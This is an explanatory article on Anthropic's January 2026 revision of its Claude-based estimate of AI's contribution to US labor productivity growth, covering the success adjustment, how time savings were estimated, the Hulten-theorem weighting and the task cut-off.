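# Anthropic's January 2026 revision of its AI productivity estimate

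## What Anthropic changed in January 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, uses records of how people work with Claude to estimate how much AI could add to the growth of US labor productivity, or output per hour of work. In November 2025, *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (Tamkin and McCrory, 2025) gave the company's first estimate, 1.8 percentage points a year for ten years. The estimate was based on the time Claude appeared to save on each task, with no deduction for failed attempts.

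Anthropic (2026) made that deduction in the fourth report of its Economic Index, published on 15 January. It multiplied each task's gain by the share of that task's conversations that Claude had classed as successful after reading the transcripts. The estimate fell to 1.2 points a year on data from Claude.ai, the consumer chat service, and to 1.0 on data from the API (application programming interface), which customers, mostly businesses, use to call Claude from their own software.

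### How far the estimate fell

Anthropic writes at the start of its chapter on productivity that the adjustment "roughly halves the implied gains", from 1.8 to about 1.0. Those figures cover only the API data, and even there "halves" overstates the cut, which is about 44%. The cut on Claude.ai data is a third. Anthropic gives its figures to one decimal place, so the true API cut could be anything from 40% to 49%, still less than half. In a shorter summary from the same day, Anthropic (2026) puts the drop at "about one-third" for Claude.ai and "slightly more" for the API, which understates the API cut a little.

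The estimate falls below half of the original 1.8 percentage points a year only with a second correction, for tasks that are essential to a job and that AI does not speed up. With both corrections, and one particular assumption about how much these tasks limit productivity gains, Anthropic gets 0.8 and 0.6. The table gives the results, with the cut from 1.8 in brackets.

| Calculation | Claude.ai data | API data |
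|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Adjusted for success | 1.2 (33%) | 1.0 (44%) |
| Adjusted for success and bottlenecks | 0.8 (56%) | 0.6 (67%) |

These percentages refer to AI's contribution to growth, and total growth would change much less. US labor productivity has grown by about 1.8% a year since 2019, so adding the original estimate to that trend gives 3.6% a year, and adding the revised ones gives 3.0% or 2.8%.

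### What the number measures

The recent growth rate and the November estimate both happen to be 1.8, which makes the common confusion between percent and percentage points worse. A rise of 1.8 percentage points would double growth of 1.8%, while a rise of 1.8 percent would bring it only to 1.83%. Tamkin and McCrory wrote "1.8%" where they meant percentage points; the January report uses the correct unit. The trade outlet PYMNTS made a larger error in *Anthropic Says AI Could Nearly Double US Productivity Growth*, writing that AI helps growth accelerate "to 1.8% annually", which is roughly the existing rate.

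Labor productivity can rise because workers find a better way of doing the same job or because their employer buys them more equipment. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that neither extra labor nor extra capital explains. Tamkin and McCrory estimate it by multiplying the gain in labor productivity by labor's share of national income, which they take as 0.6. Their 1.8 points become about 1.1 points of TFP growth, and the revised estimates become about 0.7 and 0.6 at the same labor share. For comparison, they give average US TFP growth as 0.7% a year from 2015 to 2024 and 1.6% from 1995 to 2004.

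The distinction matters when comparing Anthropic's estimate with another economist's, because a TFP figure will look smaller than a labor productivity figure even when the two economists agree. Peter McCrory told TIME that in models of this kind, labor productivity growth would typically equal GDP growth, assuming a fixed supply of labor. TIME seems to apply his remark to the TFP figure of 1.1, but by his reasoning it applies to the labor productivity figure of 1.8.

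Anthropic builds the estimate from individual tasks listed in O*NET, a US government database of the tasks in each occupation. The most common task in Anthropic's data is "modifying software to correct errors". Anthropic assigns each conversation to the task it most resembles, and weights each task in proportion to the working time and wages that the economy devotes to it. The categories are coarse, and Anthropic points out that a debugging task may be a one-line fix or the overhaul of a whole codebase. Anthropic treats tasks that do not appear in the data as unaffected by AI.

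### The two documents and the Economic Index

The November estimate comes from a research note by two Anthropic employees, Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics. The PDF is dated 5 November 2025, but the web version from Anthropic (2025) is dated 25 November, which is more likely the public release date. Anthropic revised the estimate itself, and both Tamkin and McCrory took part. The lead authors of the January report, *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026), are Ruth Appel, Maxim Massenkoff and McCrory, and their co-authors are Miles McCain, Ryan Heller, Tyler Neylon and Tamkin. They thank an outside economist, Pascual Restrepo, for suggesting the bottleneck calculation.

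The Economic Index is Anthropic's ongoing series of reports and public datasets on how people use Claude, beginning with data from January 2025. Earlier editions broke down usage by occupation and wage level, covered software development in more detail, and compared countries and US states. Anthropic also has a website for exploring usage in every US state and in hundreds of occupations. In the edition after the January report, Anthropic (2026) says the series is meant to understand AI's economic effects early enough for researchers and policymakers to prepare.

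The fourth report introduced new measurements, which Anthropic calls "economic primitives", that made the revision possible. Claude reads each transcript and answers a fixed list of questions about how complex the task was, what skills it required, whether it was for work, study or private life, how much Claude decided on its own, and whether Claude succeeded. The November note had no measure of success. Tamkin and McCrory had described a closely related gap as the most notable limit of their method: they could not see the time people spend outside the chat, including the time they spend checking Claude's output. They had also promised to keep updating the estimate as part of the Index. In January, Anthropic called the neglect of reliability a "salient critique" of the earlier analysis and used the success measure to gauge how much it mattered.

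Productivity is a small part of the January report, which mostly covers where people use Claude, what they use it for, and which occupations would lose their more skilled tasks if AI took over the work it can already do.

### The two samples

Anthropic based its November note on 100,000 Claude.ai conversations. For the January report, it took two new random samples from 13 to 20 November 2025, one of a million Claude.ai conversations and one of a million API records. Most of the sampled conversations used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sampling ended just before Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5.

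Before making any adjustment, Anthropic repeated the original calculation on both samples and got 1.8 each time, so the new data did not cause the estimate to fall. The match on Claude.ai data is only weak confirmation, because Anthropic had to choose a cut-off for very rare tasks and picked the one that reproduced its earlier result.

The samples differ in ways that affect how to read the two revised figures. The Claude.ai sample covers users on the Free, Pro and Max plans, and each record is a whole conversation, often with many turns. Each API record is a single request with Claude's response. Some of these pairs come from the middle of a longer session, but Anthropic can only analyze each pair by itself because API requests include nothing that links them to earlier ones. If a customer's software sends a poor answer back to Claude and gets a good one, the data contain two unrelated records.

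Anthropic classifies 74% of API records as work, compared with 46% on Claude.ai, where another 19% are coursework and 35% are personal. Anthropic also assigns coursework to O*NET tasks, and education is the second-largest occupational category on Claude.ai, consisting mostly of help with coursework and the preparation of teaching materials. API use is more concentrated. The ten most common tasks account for 32% of API records and 24% of those on Claude.ai, and computer and mathematical tasks make up nearly half of API traffic and about a third of Claude.ai conversations.

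We would be cautious about treating 1.0 as the more relevant number for the economy. Most API customers are businesses, so the API sample is closer to commercial use, but it is also narrower, and its single-exchange format may make Claude look less reliable than it is in practice. Neither sample covers use of other companies' models.

### What both estimates assume

For both the original and the revised figures, Anthropic assumed that AI models, and people's skill in using them, stay as they were in late 2025, and that the whole US economy adopts AI over ten years for the tasks in the data. Tamkin and McCrory wrote that their result "isn't a prediction of the future", and described it as an exercise in what current usage patterns would imply.

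The assumptions skew the estimate in opposite directions. Holding the models fixed probably makes it too low for a ten-year period, and Anthropic suggested in November that it might be an approximate lower bound as models progress. Assuming universal adoption is generous, at least for the first years, and Anthropic conceded that uneven adoption could reduce the gains in the short term. TIME, which advised readers to take the November numbers "with a large pinch of salt", pointed out a further assumption that workers use all the time they save to do more work, rather than using some of it for their children or laundry.

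The first assumption was out of date before the revision appeared. Anthropic noted in its January summary that Claude had become "substantially more powerful" since the sampling, with the release of Opus 4.5. The adjustment for failure applies late-2025 failure rates to a full decade, although Anthropic expected success rates to improve.

Anthropic has since tried an approach that lets AI capabilities change. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a September working paper co-written by McCrory, models three scenarios for AI up to 2030. In the most modest, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by that year. That is below even the API estimate, but the two figures come from different exercises, so the lower one does not show that the API estimate is wrong.

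### How the press described the change

Much of the coverage on the day left out the revision. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) led with the finding that AI was mostly helping people do their jobs, and did not mention the productivity estimate. It did quote McCrory on the underlying problem, that Claude tends to struggle most with the most complex tasks people bring to it, and cautioned that Anthropic has an interest in making its technology look revolutionary. Lowering a headline estimate runs against that interest, though Anthropic still called a gain of one point a year notable. Goldman's Fortune article, *Worried about AI taking your job?* (2026), was also about jobs, and noted that the research predated Opus 4.5.

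The most pointed account is The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. Its full headline attributes the cut to Claude's "real-world failure rates". The article gives the correct ranges, 1.0 to 1.2 percentage points after adjusting for success and 0.6 to 0.8 after also accounting for bottlenecks. The headline's "in half" follows Anthropic's own loose wording.

"Forecasts" is the wrong word, since Anthropic had expressly declined to make one. The mistake is understandable because the estimate describes growth "over the next decade", and Tamkin and McCrory placed it on a chart of other researchers' predictions. In cutting the estimate, Anthropic changed how it counts the gains from a fixed set of models, not how much growth it expects. It said in the same report that better models could increase the gains.

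The phrase "real-world failure rates" is about half right. The conversations are real and users chose the tasks themselves, unlike in a benchmark, but Claude judged success from the transcripts. Anthropic did not observe whether the code ran the following week or whether a client accepted the memo. Claude may therefore have counted a conversation as a success even though the user later found an error, or counted an API record as a failure when it came from the middle of a session that ended well.

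## How time savings were estimated from conversations

For its November 2025 estimate, Anthropic gave Claude 100,000 anonymized transcripts from Claude.ai. For each one, Claude estimated how many hours a professional would have needed without AI and how many minutes the user spent with Claude. Anthropic did not time anyone or ask users how long their work had taken. The time saving is one minus the ratio of the time with AI to the time without it, so doing an hour's work in 10 minutes is a saving of 83%, or a sixfold speedup.

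According to Anthropic's description, its researchers use an internal tool, now called Anthropic Insights, that asks Claude the questions and tallies its numeric answers. The researchers do not read the conversations, which protects users' privacy. After giving three outside research groups access to the tool, Anthropic (2026) warned that the results are sensitive to how a question is worded and that errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the underlying conversations.

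### The two questions

In the first prompt, Anthropic asks Claude to estimate how many hours "a competent professional" would need for the tasks Claude did in the conversation. Claude has to assume this person has all the necessary skills, background and tools. It writes two to five sentences of reasoning before giving a number.

The imagined professional may be very different from the person in the conversation. If a tenant asks about a lease, the calculation compares the minutes the tenant spent with Claude to the hours a lawyer would need without it. The tenant alone might have needed much longer than the lawyer, or given up. Appel and colleagues, using a sample from mid-November 2025, report that Claude judged the user able to do the task unaided in 88% of Claude.ai conversations. By that judgment, users in the other 12% could not have done the same work alone, even slowly.

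The estimates assume a well-briefed professional, which probably understates the savings because a real employer would also have to find that person and explain the job. Anthropic acknowledges this and notes that the estimates overstate the savings where Claude's work is worse than a professional's. The prompt does not tell Claude to exclude failed or abandoned work. If a conversation contains three broken versions of a script before a working one, Claude could estimate the professional's time for one script or for all four.

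In the second prompt, Anthropic asked Claude to estimate how many minutes the user spent completing the tasks with the model. Anthropic told Claude to consider the number and complexity of the user's messages, and to allow time for reading replies, thinking of questions and reviewing the output. The prompt also refers to realistic typing and reading speeds, which suggests that Claude worked from the text alone, without timestamps. The estimate was also meant to include time spent outside the conversation on carrying out suggestions or running code, if directly relevant to the task, so Claude had to guess how long some work took without any record of it in the transcript.

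### From conversations to tasks

Anthropic matched each conversation to an O*NET task and took the median of the time estimates for each task. It used medians because Claude sometimes gives extreme answers, and a single extreme answer can dominate a mean but has little effect on a median. In a note to the PDF version, Anthropic mentions programming tasks that Claude estimated would take a person years or be worth millions of dollars.

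For an overall average, Anthropic weighted each task's median by the number of conversations about that task:

average time = Σ (conversations in task × median time for task) ÷ total conversations

For example, if 300 debugging conversations have a median of one hour and 100 lesson-planning conversations have a median of three hours, the average is 1.5 hours. Anthropic describes this as the more conservative approach, which seems right. But if a few debugging sessions really did replace a week of work each, the median would hardly reflect them.

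### How much time Claude appeared to save

On this measure, the average task would take a professional 1.4 hours. Anthropic valued that time at about $55 per task, using government wage data for the matching occupations. It estimated an average time saving of about 80%, a fivefold speedup. The median saving was higher across conversations (84%) than across O*NET tasks (81%), presumably because the more common tasks have somewhat larger savings.

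For most tasks the saving was between 50% and 95%, with a peak between 80% and 90%. That range corresponds to speedups from twofold to twentyfold. The table gives some of Anthropic's examples, with the speedup each saving implies.

| Kind of work | Time saving | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Checking diagnostic images | 20% | 1.25x |
| Hardware issues | 56% | 2.3x |
| Interpreting financial data | 80% | 5x |
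| Writing invoices, memos and other documents | 87% | 7.7x |
| Healthcare assistance | 90% | 10x |
| Compiling information from reports | 95% | 20x |

Anthropic says the figure for diagnostic images is low because experts can already check them quickly. Compiling information from reports is mostly reading and extraction, which Claude does much faster than people. Both explanations are plausible, but Anthropic did not test them.

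Anthropic's most extreme example is curriculum development. Claude estimated that a professional would need 4.5 hours (270 minutes) and that users spent 11 minutes. Users therefore spent about 4% of the professional's time, which is a saving of 96% and a speedup of almost 25x. At teachers' average hourly wage, the 4.5 hours would cost $115.

Estimated task length varied widely by occupation. Management tasks would take a professional 2.0 hours on average and legal tasks 1.8 hours, while food preparation, installation and transportation tasks would take between 0.3 and 0.5 hours. Occupational groups with higher average wages also tended to have longer tasks (a correlation of 0.8), so costs differed more than times. The average management task would cost $133, and the average food preparation task $8.

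### Testing Claude's estimates

Anthropic ran two tests. The first checked whether small changes in the prompt's wording would change the answers. For example, one version referred to an "employee with appropriate skills" and another to a "skilled professional". Anthropic ran each version on 1,800 conversations that users had agreed to share. The correlations between versions were 0.89 to 0.93 on a logarithmic scale.

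The correlation shows that Claude ranks and spaces tasks in much the same way however Anthropic describes the worker, but not that the times are right, or even that the different wordings produce similar times. If one wording had doubled every estimate, the correlation would have been perfect, because doubling adds the same amount to the logarithm of each estimate.

For the second test, Anthropic compared Claude's estimates with real working times. It used 1,000 tickets from open-source software projects, each describing a task such as a bug to fix. Developers had estimated how long each task would take, then tracked the actual time. Claude saw only the ticket's title and description and had to reply with a number of hours, without any reasoning.

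The rank correlation with the tracked times was 0.44 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates and 0.50 for those of the developers, who knew the code and had seen how long similar work took. On this basis, Anthropic calls Claude's estimates "only slightly worse" than the developers'. The gap is larger on the logarithmic scale, where the correlations were 0.46 for Claude and 0.67 for the developers. Squaring these figures shows that Claude's estimates account for about 21% of the variation in tracked times, and the developers' for about 45%. The logarithmic result is arguably more relevant here, since Anthropic later adds up logarithms of the speedups to get its figure for the economy.

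Giving Claude ten example tickets with their true times hardly helped. The logarithmic correlation rose to 0.48, but the rank correlation fell to 0.39. Sonnet 4.5 did better than the older Sonnet 4, which somewhat supports Anthropic's expectation that newer models will estimate time more accurately.

It is hard to know how far the ticket results apply to conversations. With a transcript, Claude can see the finished work and reason before answering, so it may do better than it did with tickets. But the tickets cover only software development, and Anthropic has no comparable test for legal work or teaching, where it also reports large savings.

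#### What compressed estimates do to the savings

In its ticket estimates, Claude overestimated how long short tasks would take and underestimated long ones. Suppose a job takes 20 minutes by hand and 10 minutes with Claude. If Claude thinks it would take 40 minutes by hand, the estimated saving is 75% instead of 50%. If a job takes ten hours by hand and one hour with Claude, but Claude thinks it would take five hours by hand, the estimated saving is 80% instead of 90%.

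If the estimates of users' time are accurate, compression makes savings look too large on short tasks and too small on long ones. The effect on the average depends on the mix of tasks. Anthropic found that Claude overestimated more often than it underestimated, and concluded that actual task lengths "may be slightly shorter" than the reported ones, which would make the true savings smaller too. Anthropic does not give the size of the average error. If Claude's estimates of unaided time were double the true times, an estimated saving of 80% would actually be 60%.

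#### The estimate that the tickets do not test

A time saving depends on estimates of how long a professional would take without AI and how long the user spent working with Claude. The tickets can test only the first estimate, because they contain no conversations with Claude. The wording test that Anthropic describes also concerned the time without AI.

Appel and colleagues obscure this in the January report, where they describe both durations and say Anthropic had validated the approach in previous work. They did test the January questions with and without written reasoning, and kept the reasoning for both time estimates because it substantially improved performance. They give no accuracy figures for either estimate.

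The estimates of users' time may be unreliable. In the data for the January report, Claude estimated that software requests would take a professional 3.3 hours unaided and requests about managing personal life 1.8 hours, but that users spent 15.8 and 14.7 minutes on them, respectively. People may really spend about a quarter of an hour with Claude in both cases, or Claude may default to a typical figure when the transcript contains little evidence of the time spent. If Claude is defaulting to a typical figure, most of the variation in savings between tasks comes from the estimates of unaided time.

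METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, applied Anthropic's ratio to 5,305 transcripts that seven of its staff had produced in January 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It avoided guessing the time with AI by adding up the ten-minute windows in which a person typed at least one message. GPT-5 estimated how long an experienced software engineer would have needed without AI, leaving out failed and abandoned work. The speedups ranged from about 1.5x to 13x across the seven people, equivalent to time savings of 33% to 92%.

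METR compared GPT-5's time estimates with 34 estimates by its staff. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation was 0.83, and GPT-5's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of the staff's. This is much better than Claude's result on the tickets, but the sample is tiny and the comparison was with people's estimates, not tracked times. GPT-5's estimate was the longer one in most cases. When METR asked several staff members how much faster Claude Code had made their work on particular days, all of their answers were below the method's central estimate. METR treats its speedups as a "soft upper bound" on the true gain.

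Models tended to overestimate unaided time in both Anthropic's test and METR's, so the November estimate of time savings is more likely than not too high. METR has since used Anthropic's tool to compare Claude's time estimates with known completion times from an earlier study of developers. Anthropic reports that the two correlated but gives no coefficient, and METR had not finished its analysis.

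### Why the January averages are higher

For the Claude.ai conversations in the January report, Appel and colleagues give an average task time of 3.1 hours without AI and 15.4 minutes with it. The November figure was 1.4 hours without AI, so people seem to have started bringing Claude tasks more than twice as long. Dividing 3.1 hours by 15.4 minutes also gives a speedup of about 12x, or a time saving of 92%, well above the November average of about 80%.

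The reports use different kinds of average. The November figure is a weighted average of task medians, which limits the influence of extreme answers. Appel and colleagues call theirs a "global average" over 999,875 conversations. Anthropic's *Data Documentation* for the January release defines each time estimate's mean as the mean across all conversations and lists the median separately, so 3.1 hours and 15.4 minutes are almost certainly plain means.

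A few long tasks can greatly raise a plain mean. If nine conversations each involve an hour of work and a tenth involves 22 hours, the mean is 3.1 hours, although the median is one hour. Given how often Claude produces extreme estimates, the change of statistic could account for much of the rise from 1.4 to 3.1 hours. Anthropic also drew a separate sample for the January report and made small changes to the time prompts, so readers cannot tell from the published averages whether tasks became longer. The January release includes a median and a conversation count for individual O*NET tasks, which would allow a closer comparison.

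Similar caution applies to the January speedups. Appel and colleagues report an average speedup of 9x for Claude.ai prompts that take 12 years of schooling to understand and 12x for those that take 16. A few very high values can raise such averages well above the typical speedup.

For the API, the average times are 1.7 hours without AI and 5 minutes with it, which would be a speedup of about 20x. The 5-minute figure is hard to interpret because a company's software may have sent the request automatically. The record would not include any time an employee later spent checking the result.

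### Work that does not appear in the transcript

This problem also affects Claude.ai, and it is probably the most serious weakness in the November savings estimates. A user may spend an hour checking Claude's figures or rewriting its draft after the chat ends. The second prompt tells Claude to allow for some outside work, but Claude can't see whether the user did any.

A little extra work lowers the estimated speedup most when that speedup is largest. In the curriculum example, another 11 minutes of checking would cut the speedup from almost 25x to about 12x, although the time saving would fall only from 96% to 92%. A full hour of checking and revision would bring the total to 71 minutes, reducing the speedup to 3.8x and the saving to 74%, which is still more than three hours of the teacher's time.

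People may also continue the same piece of work in a new conversation, which Anthropic recognizes would reduce the true savings. METR found a related problem in its own data. A model that reads each transcript separately cannot detect when someone is retrying a task that failed in an earlier session, or has undone the earlier work, so the method may count the same professional hours twice.

Randomized trials, which compare people working with and without AI, have typically found smaller savings than Anthropic did. Anthropic suggests this may be partly because conversations don't show all the time people spend checking and revising, and partly because the trials used older models.

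Even a perfect record of the user's time would not show whether the user would have done the work without Claude. METR cites an internal Anthropic survey in which staff said that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened without it. Suppose someone spends 20 minutes with Claude on a chart that would have taken three hours by hand, and would not otherwise have made it. The method records a saving of 160 minutes. The chart may be useful, but it is probably worth less to that person than three hours of work. Epoch AI, a research group that adapted METR's method to proposed code changes, similarly warns that some of the code might not have been worth writing without AI, so the estimated time without AI overstates the gain.

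People also tend to bring Claude the versions of a task that they expect it to handle well. A teacher might ask for help with a standard worksheet but write a difficult assessment alone, and both could fall under the same O*NET task. The time saved on the worksheet would then be a poor guide to the time saved on all such work. This selection problem matters for the economy-wide estimate because Anthropic applies each task's measured saving to every instance of that task.

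The method estimates the user's time separately for each conversation, so it may count the same minutes more than once when someone runs several AI sessions at once. This could make the savings look too small. METR avoided the problem by counting each ten-minute window only once per person. The person with the highest speedup in its sample averaged more than two main agents running at a time. Running several sessions at once is probably much less common among the Claude.ai users in Anthropic's sample than among programmers who work with agents.

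In April 2026, Anthropic launched a survey on how people think AI is changing their work. In the June 2026 edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had been unable to see Claude's effects outside user sessions, and reported the survey's first findings.

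## How the savings became 1.8 percentage points a year

How much a time saving on one task affects the economy depends on how much paid work consists of that task. Anthropic therefore weighted the gain on each task by that task's share of US wages, added up the results, and spread the total over ten years.

### Hulten's theorem

The weights come from a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. When a producer becomes slightly more productive, economy-wide TFP rises by that gain multiplied by the producer's Domar weight, which is its sales as a share of GDP. If electricity sales equal 4% of GDP and electricity companies become 1% more productive, TFP rises by 0.04%. The theorem applies to a competitive economy without distortions, and it can be used without knowing who buys the electricity or what they could use instead.

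Anthropic applied the theorem to tasks, as the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu had done before. For a task that depends mostly on labor, the weight is the task's share of all wages multiplied by labor's share of national income. The labor share cancels out when Anthropic converts TFP into labor productivity, which leaves this sum:

annual gain = 1/10 × Σ over occupations [wage share × Σ over tasks (time share × log gain)]

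The wage share is the occupation's share of all US wages, and the time share is the fraction of the occupation's working time spent on the task. The log gain is the natural logarithm of the speedup. Logarithms allow gains to be added. For example, two successive doublings of speed make a fourfold speedup, and ln 2 + ln 2 = ln 4.

| Time saving | Speedup | Log gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25x | 0.22 |
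| 50% | 2x | 0.69 |
| 80% | 5x | 1.61 |
| 90% | 10x | 2.30 |
| 95% | 20x | 3.00 |

Moving from an 80% saving to a 95% saving frees only nine more minutes of each hour, but it nearly doubles the log gain. The sum is therefore sensitive to errors in the largest savings. In the curriculum example, an unrecorded hour of checking would cut the time saving from 96% to 74% and the log gain from 3.2 to 1.3.

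Adhikari (2026), in *The AI Productivity Gap*, an online comparison of Anthropic's method with Acemoglu's, points out that Acemoglu uses the fraction of time saved instead of the logarithm. The two are close for a 20% saving (0.20 against 0.22), but for an 80% saving the logarithm is twice the fraction, so Acemoglu's version would roughly halve Anthropic's total for the same tasks and savings.

### Where the weights come from

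Each occupation's task list comes from O*NET. To estimate how workers divide their time, Anthropic gave Claude an occupation's title and full task list and asked how many hours a week a typical worker spends on each task. Anthropic rescaled the hours afterward, so it told Claude not to worry about whether they added up to 40. Claude estimated, for example, that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code and 15% analyzing and rewriting programs.

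For wages, Anthropic used the government's Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics for May 2024. It multiplied the number of people in each occupation by their average wage, then divided the result by the total for all occupations.

The wage data are solid, but the time shares are much less certain. Neither of Anthropic's tests of Claude's time estimates covered the shares, which Anthropic describes as "only approximate". Anthropic also notes that O*NET lists leave out important parts of work, such as relationships and tacit knowledge. It rescales the hours to fill the whole week, which assigns any time workers spend on unlisted activities to the listed tasks. If AI mostly helps with the listed tasks, this makes the estimate too high.

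Anthropic counts no gain for tasks missing from the Claude data, and calls this assumption conservative. For tasks that appear in the data, it counts the full measured gain every time anyone in the US performs them.

Each task's weight depends on the time and wages that employers devote to it, not on the number of conversations about it. Debugging's 6% share of Claude.ai conversations therefore does not affect its weight.

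### A small economy worked by hand

Suppose an economy has 100 accountants who earn $80,000 each and 300 cooks who earn $40,000 each. Accountants receive $8 million of the $20 million in total wages (40%), and cooks receive $12 million (60%). The time shares and speedups below are invented.

| Occupation and task | Time share | Speedup | Log gain | Time share × log gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants: writing reports | 20% | 5x | 1.61 | 0.322 |
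| Accountants: checking figures | 10% | 2x | 0.69 | 0.069 |
| Accountants: everything else | 70% | not in the data | 0 | 0 |
| Cooks: planning menus | 5% | 2x | 0.69 | 0.035 |
| Cooks: everything else | 95% | not in the data | 0 | 0 |

The accountants' total is 0.391 and the cooks' total is 0.035. Accountants receive 40% of wages and cooks receive 60%, so the weighted total is 0.4 × 0.391 + 0.6 × 0.035, or about 0.177. Accountants contribute 88% of that gain. The total equals 17.7 log points, where one log point is a change of 0.01 in the natural logarithm. Spread over ten years, it comes to about 1.8 percentage points a year.

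At the end of the decade, output per hour is about 19% higher than it would otherwise have been, and growth then returns to its earlier rate. Appel and colleagues likewise describe the underlying gain as a one-time increase that arrives over ten years. The ten-year period is an assumption. If adoption took 20 years, the same gain would add only 0.9 points a year.

### Running the sum backward

Anthropic's estimate of 1.8 percentage points a year adds up to 18 log points, or 0.18, over the decade. An average speedup of fivefold is a log gain of 1.61. If every task that AI speeds up had that gain, those tasks would account for 0.18 ÷ 1.61, or about 11%, of wages.

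This is only an illustration, since actual speedups vary and Anthropic does not publish the share. It suggests that the entire estimate comes from tasks that earn about 11% of wages, with no gain on the rest. If those tasks earned 15% of wages, the estimate would be 2.4 percentage points a year.

At the January report's average speedups of 9x and 12x, tasks earning an even smaller share of wages, 7% to 8%, would be enough to produce 1.8 points.

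Adhikari gives a much higher figure, 18% to 20% of wages, together with speedups of 9x to 12x. These numbers do not fit Anthropic's estimate, because the formula turns them into 4 to 5 points a year. The 18% to 20% might cover all the tasks that appear in the January data, including the rare ones that Anthropic left out of its main calculation, but Adhikari does not derive the figure.

### From TFP to labor productivity

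Hulten's theorem gives a gain in total factor productivity (TFP), but Anthropic's headline figure is for labor productivity. At a labor share of 0.6, the 1.8 points correspond to 1.08 points of TFP growth a year.

The other 0.72 points come from capital deepening, an increase in capital per worker. When AI makes workers more productive, an additional computer or building also yields more, so businesses have a reason to invest. In standard growth models, they keep investing until capital has grown in proportion to output. Labor productivity then rises by the TFP gain divided by the labor share, or 1.08 ÷ 0.6 = 1.8 points.

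Anthropic's headline figure therefore includes a large amount of investment that Anthropic did not estimate separately. For capital to keep up with output, the US would need about 20% more capital per hour of work by the end of the decade than it would have without AI. This seems possible over ten years, though the capital for gains in the ninth or tenth year would probably come later. In their September 2026 model, Korinek and colleagues assume that capital adjusts more slowly than this between now and 2030, so that part of the gain goes to the owners of existing capital as higher returns.

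The exact labor share has little effect on the TFP estimate. Anthropic used 0.6, the share for the whole economy, for simplicity. Acemoglu had calculated 0.57 for the industries most exposed to AI, which would lower the estimate from 1.08 to 1.03.

### Which occupations contribute most

Software developers account for 19% of the gain in the November estimate, about three times as much as any other occupation. The table converts the five largest shares into percentage points.

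| Occupation | Share of the gain | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 19% | 0.34 |
| General and operations managers | about 6% | 0.11 |
| Market research analysts and marketing specialists | 5% | 0.09 |
| Customer service representatives | 4% | 0.07 |
| Secondary school teachers | 3% | 0.05 |

Together, these five occupations contribute 37%. Without software developers, the estimate would still be about 1.5 points, so it does not depend on programming alone. This is somewhat reassuring because, although Anthropic's data are richest for programming, people may also have learned to use AI unusually well for it.

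The figure for teachers is less convincing because some of the conversations behind it may come from students doing coursework. Appel and colleagues raise a similar problem in their analysis of jobs. A conversation with Claude may match the task of giving a lecture, but it is unclear how it would reduce the time a teacher spends lecturing.

Restaurants, healthcare delivery, construction and retail contribute little to the estimate, mostly because few of their tasks appear in the data. Anthropic entered a zero for the missing tasks because it had too few conversations about them, or none, not because it had found that AI doesn't help with them.

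### Which tasks count

For the January report, Appel and colleagues counted a task only if it had at least 200 conversations in a sample of a million, or 0.02%. Tasks below that cut-off get no gain. The rest get their full gain, whether they have 200 conversations or, like debugging, about 60,000.

Appel and colleagues needed a rule for which tasks to count because the new sample was ten times as large as November's. A few tasks make up much of Claude's use and many others are very rare, so a larger sample picks up many tasks that a smaller one would miss. They say in an endnote that they chose 0.02% because it reproduced the earlier estimate of 1.8 points. When they counted every task that met their privacy minimum of 15 conversations, the same data gave roughly 5 points a year.

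Adding five percentage points a year would make output per hour about 65% higher after a decade, compared with 20% for the published estimate. At a fivefold speedup, that would mean the tasks sped up by AI account for 31% of all wages instead of 11%. By this rough calculation, tasks with 15 to 199 conversations in the sample account for about a fifth of all US wages, and including or excluding them changes the estimate far more than adjusting for failed attempts does.

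#### Anthropic's case for the cut-off

Appel and colleagues argue that the cut-off makes their results "internally consistent across samples". The privacy minimum of 15 conversations also applied in November, when the sample was 100,000, so a task had to make up at least 0.015% of conversations to count. That is close to the 0.02% they required in January.

The November cut-off of 15 conversations in 100,000 is equivalent to 150 in a million, which is lower than the revision's cut-off of 200. Anthropic does not say what the estimate would be at 150, but it would presumably be above 1.8, since a lower cut-off includes more tasks. The November cut-off was also less strict than it looks, because chance has more effect in a smaller sample. A task that made up 0.01% of use had about a one in twelve chance of reaching 15 conversations in the smaller sample, but practically no chance of reaching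 200 in the larger one.

Even a perfect match would only show that the January calculation covers about the same range of tasks as the November one. This helps in judging the revision, because it means the fall from 1.8 to 1.2 or 1.0 does not come from a change in which tasks count. But it is no reason to think that 0.02% is the right threshold.

The November cut-off came from a privacy rule and the sample size, neither of which affects whether AI saves time on a task. This made the estimate depend too much on how many conversations Anthropic sampled. If it had sampled a million in November under the same privacy rule, it would presumably have announced about 5 percentage points a year. If it had sampled 10,000, a task would have needed 0.15% of conversations to count, and the estimate would have been well below 1.8.

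The match on API data is less circular because Anthropic did not choose the cut-off to fit that sample. It is still partly a coincidence, because the API sample's narrower range of tasks lowers the total by roughly as much as its larger speedups raise it.

Appel and colleagues use different cut-offs elsewhere in the report. They require 100 conversations when they study how their measures vary across tasks, to reduce measurement error, and only 15 when they calculate how much of each occupation's work Claude can do. A task with 50 conversations can therefore count as work Claude does successfully in one part of the chapter but have no effect on the productivity estimate in another.

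#### Whether rare tasks should count

There are good reasons to be wary of the 5-point figure. Because the estimate assumes universal adoption, a task needs only 15 conversations in the sample to be counted as sped up by AI every time anyone in the country does it. Those conversations may be about an easy or unusual version of the task, and some may not be about the task at all. If Claude wrongly assigned just one conversation in 50,000 to a task, that task would have 20 conversations in the sample even if nobody had used Claude for it.

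Adhikari also suggests that the cut-off keeps out rare tasks with unreliable speedups. This is a reasonable concern for any single task, but it probably does not explain the jump to 5, because errors that are as likely to be too high as too low would mostly cancel across many tasks. Appel and colleagues attribute the increase to the number of extra tasks, calling it "mechanical".

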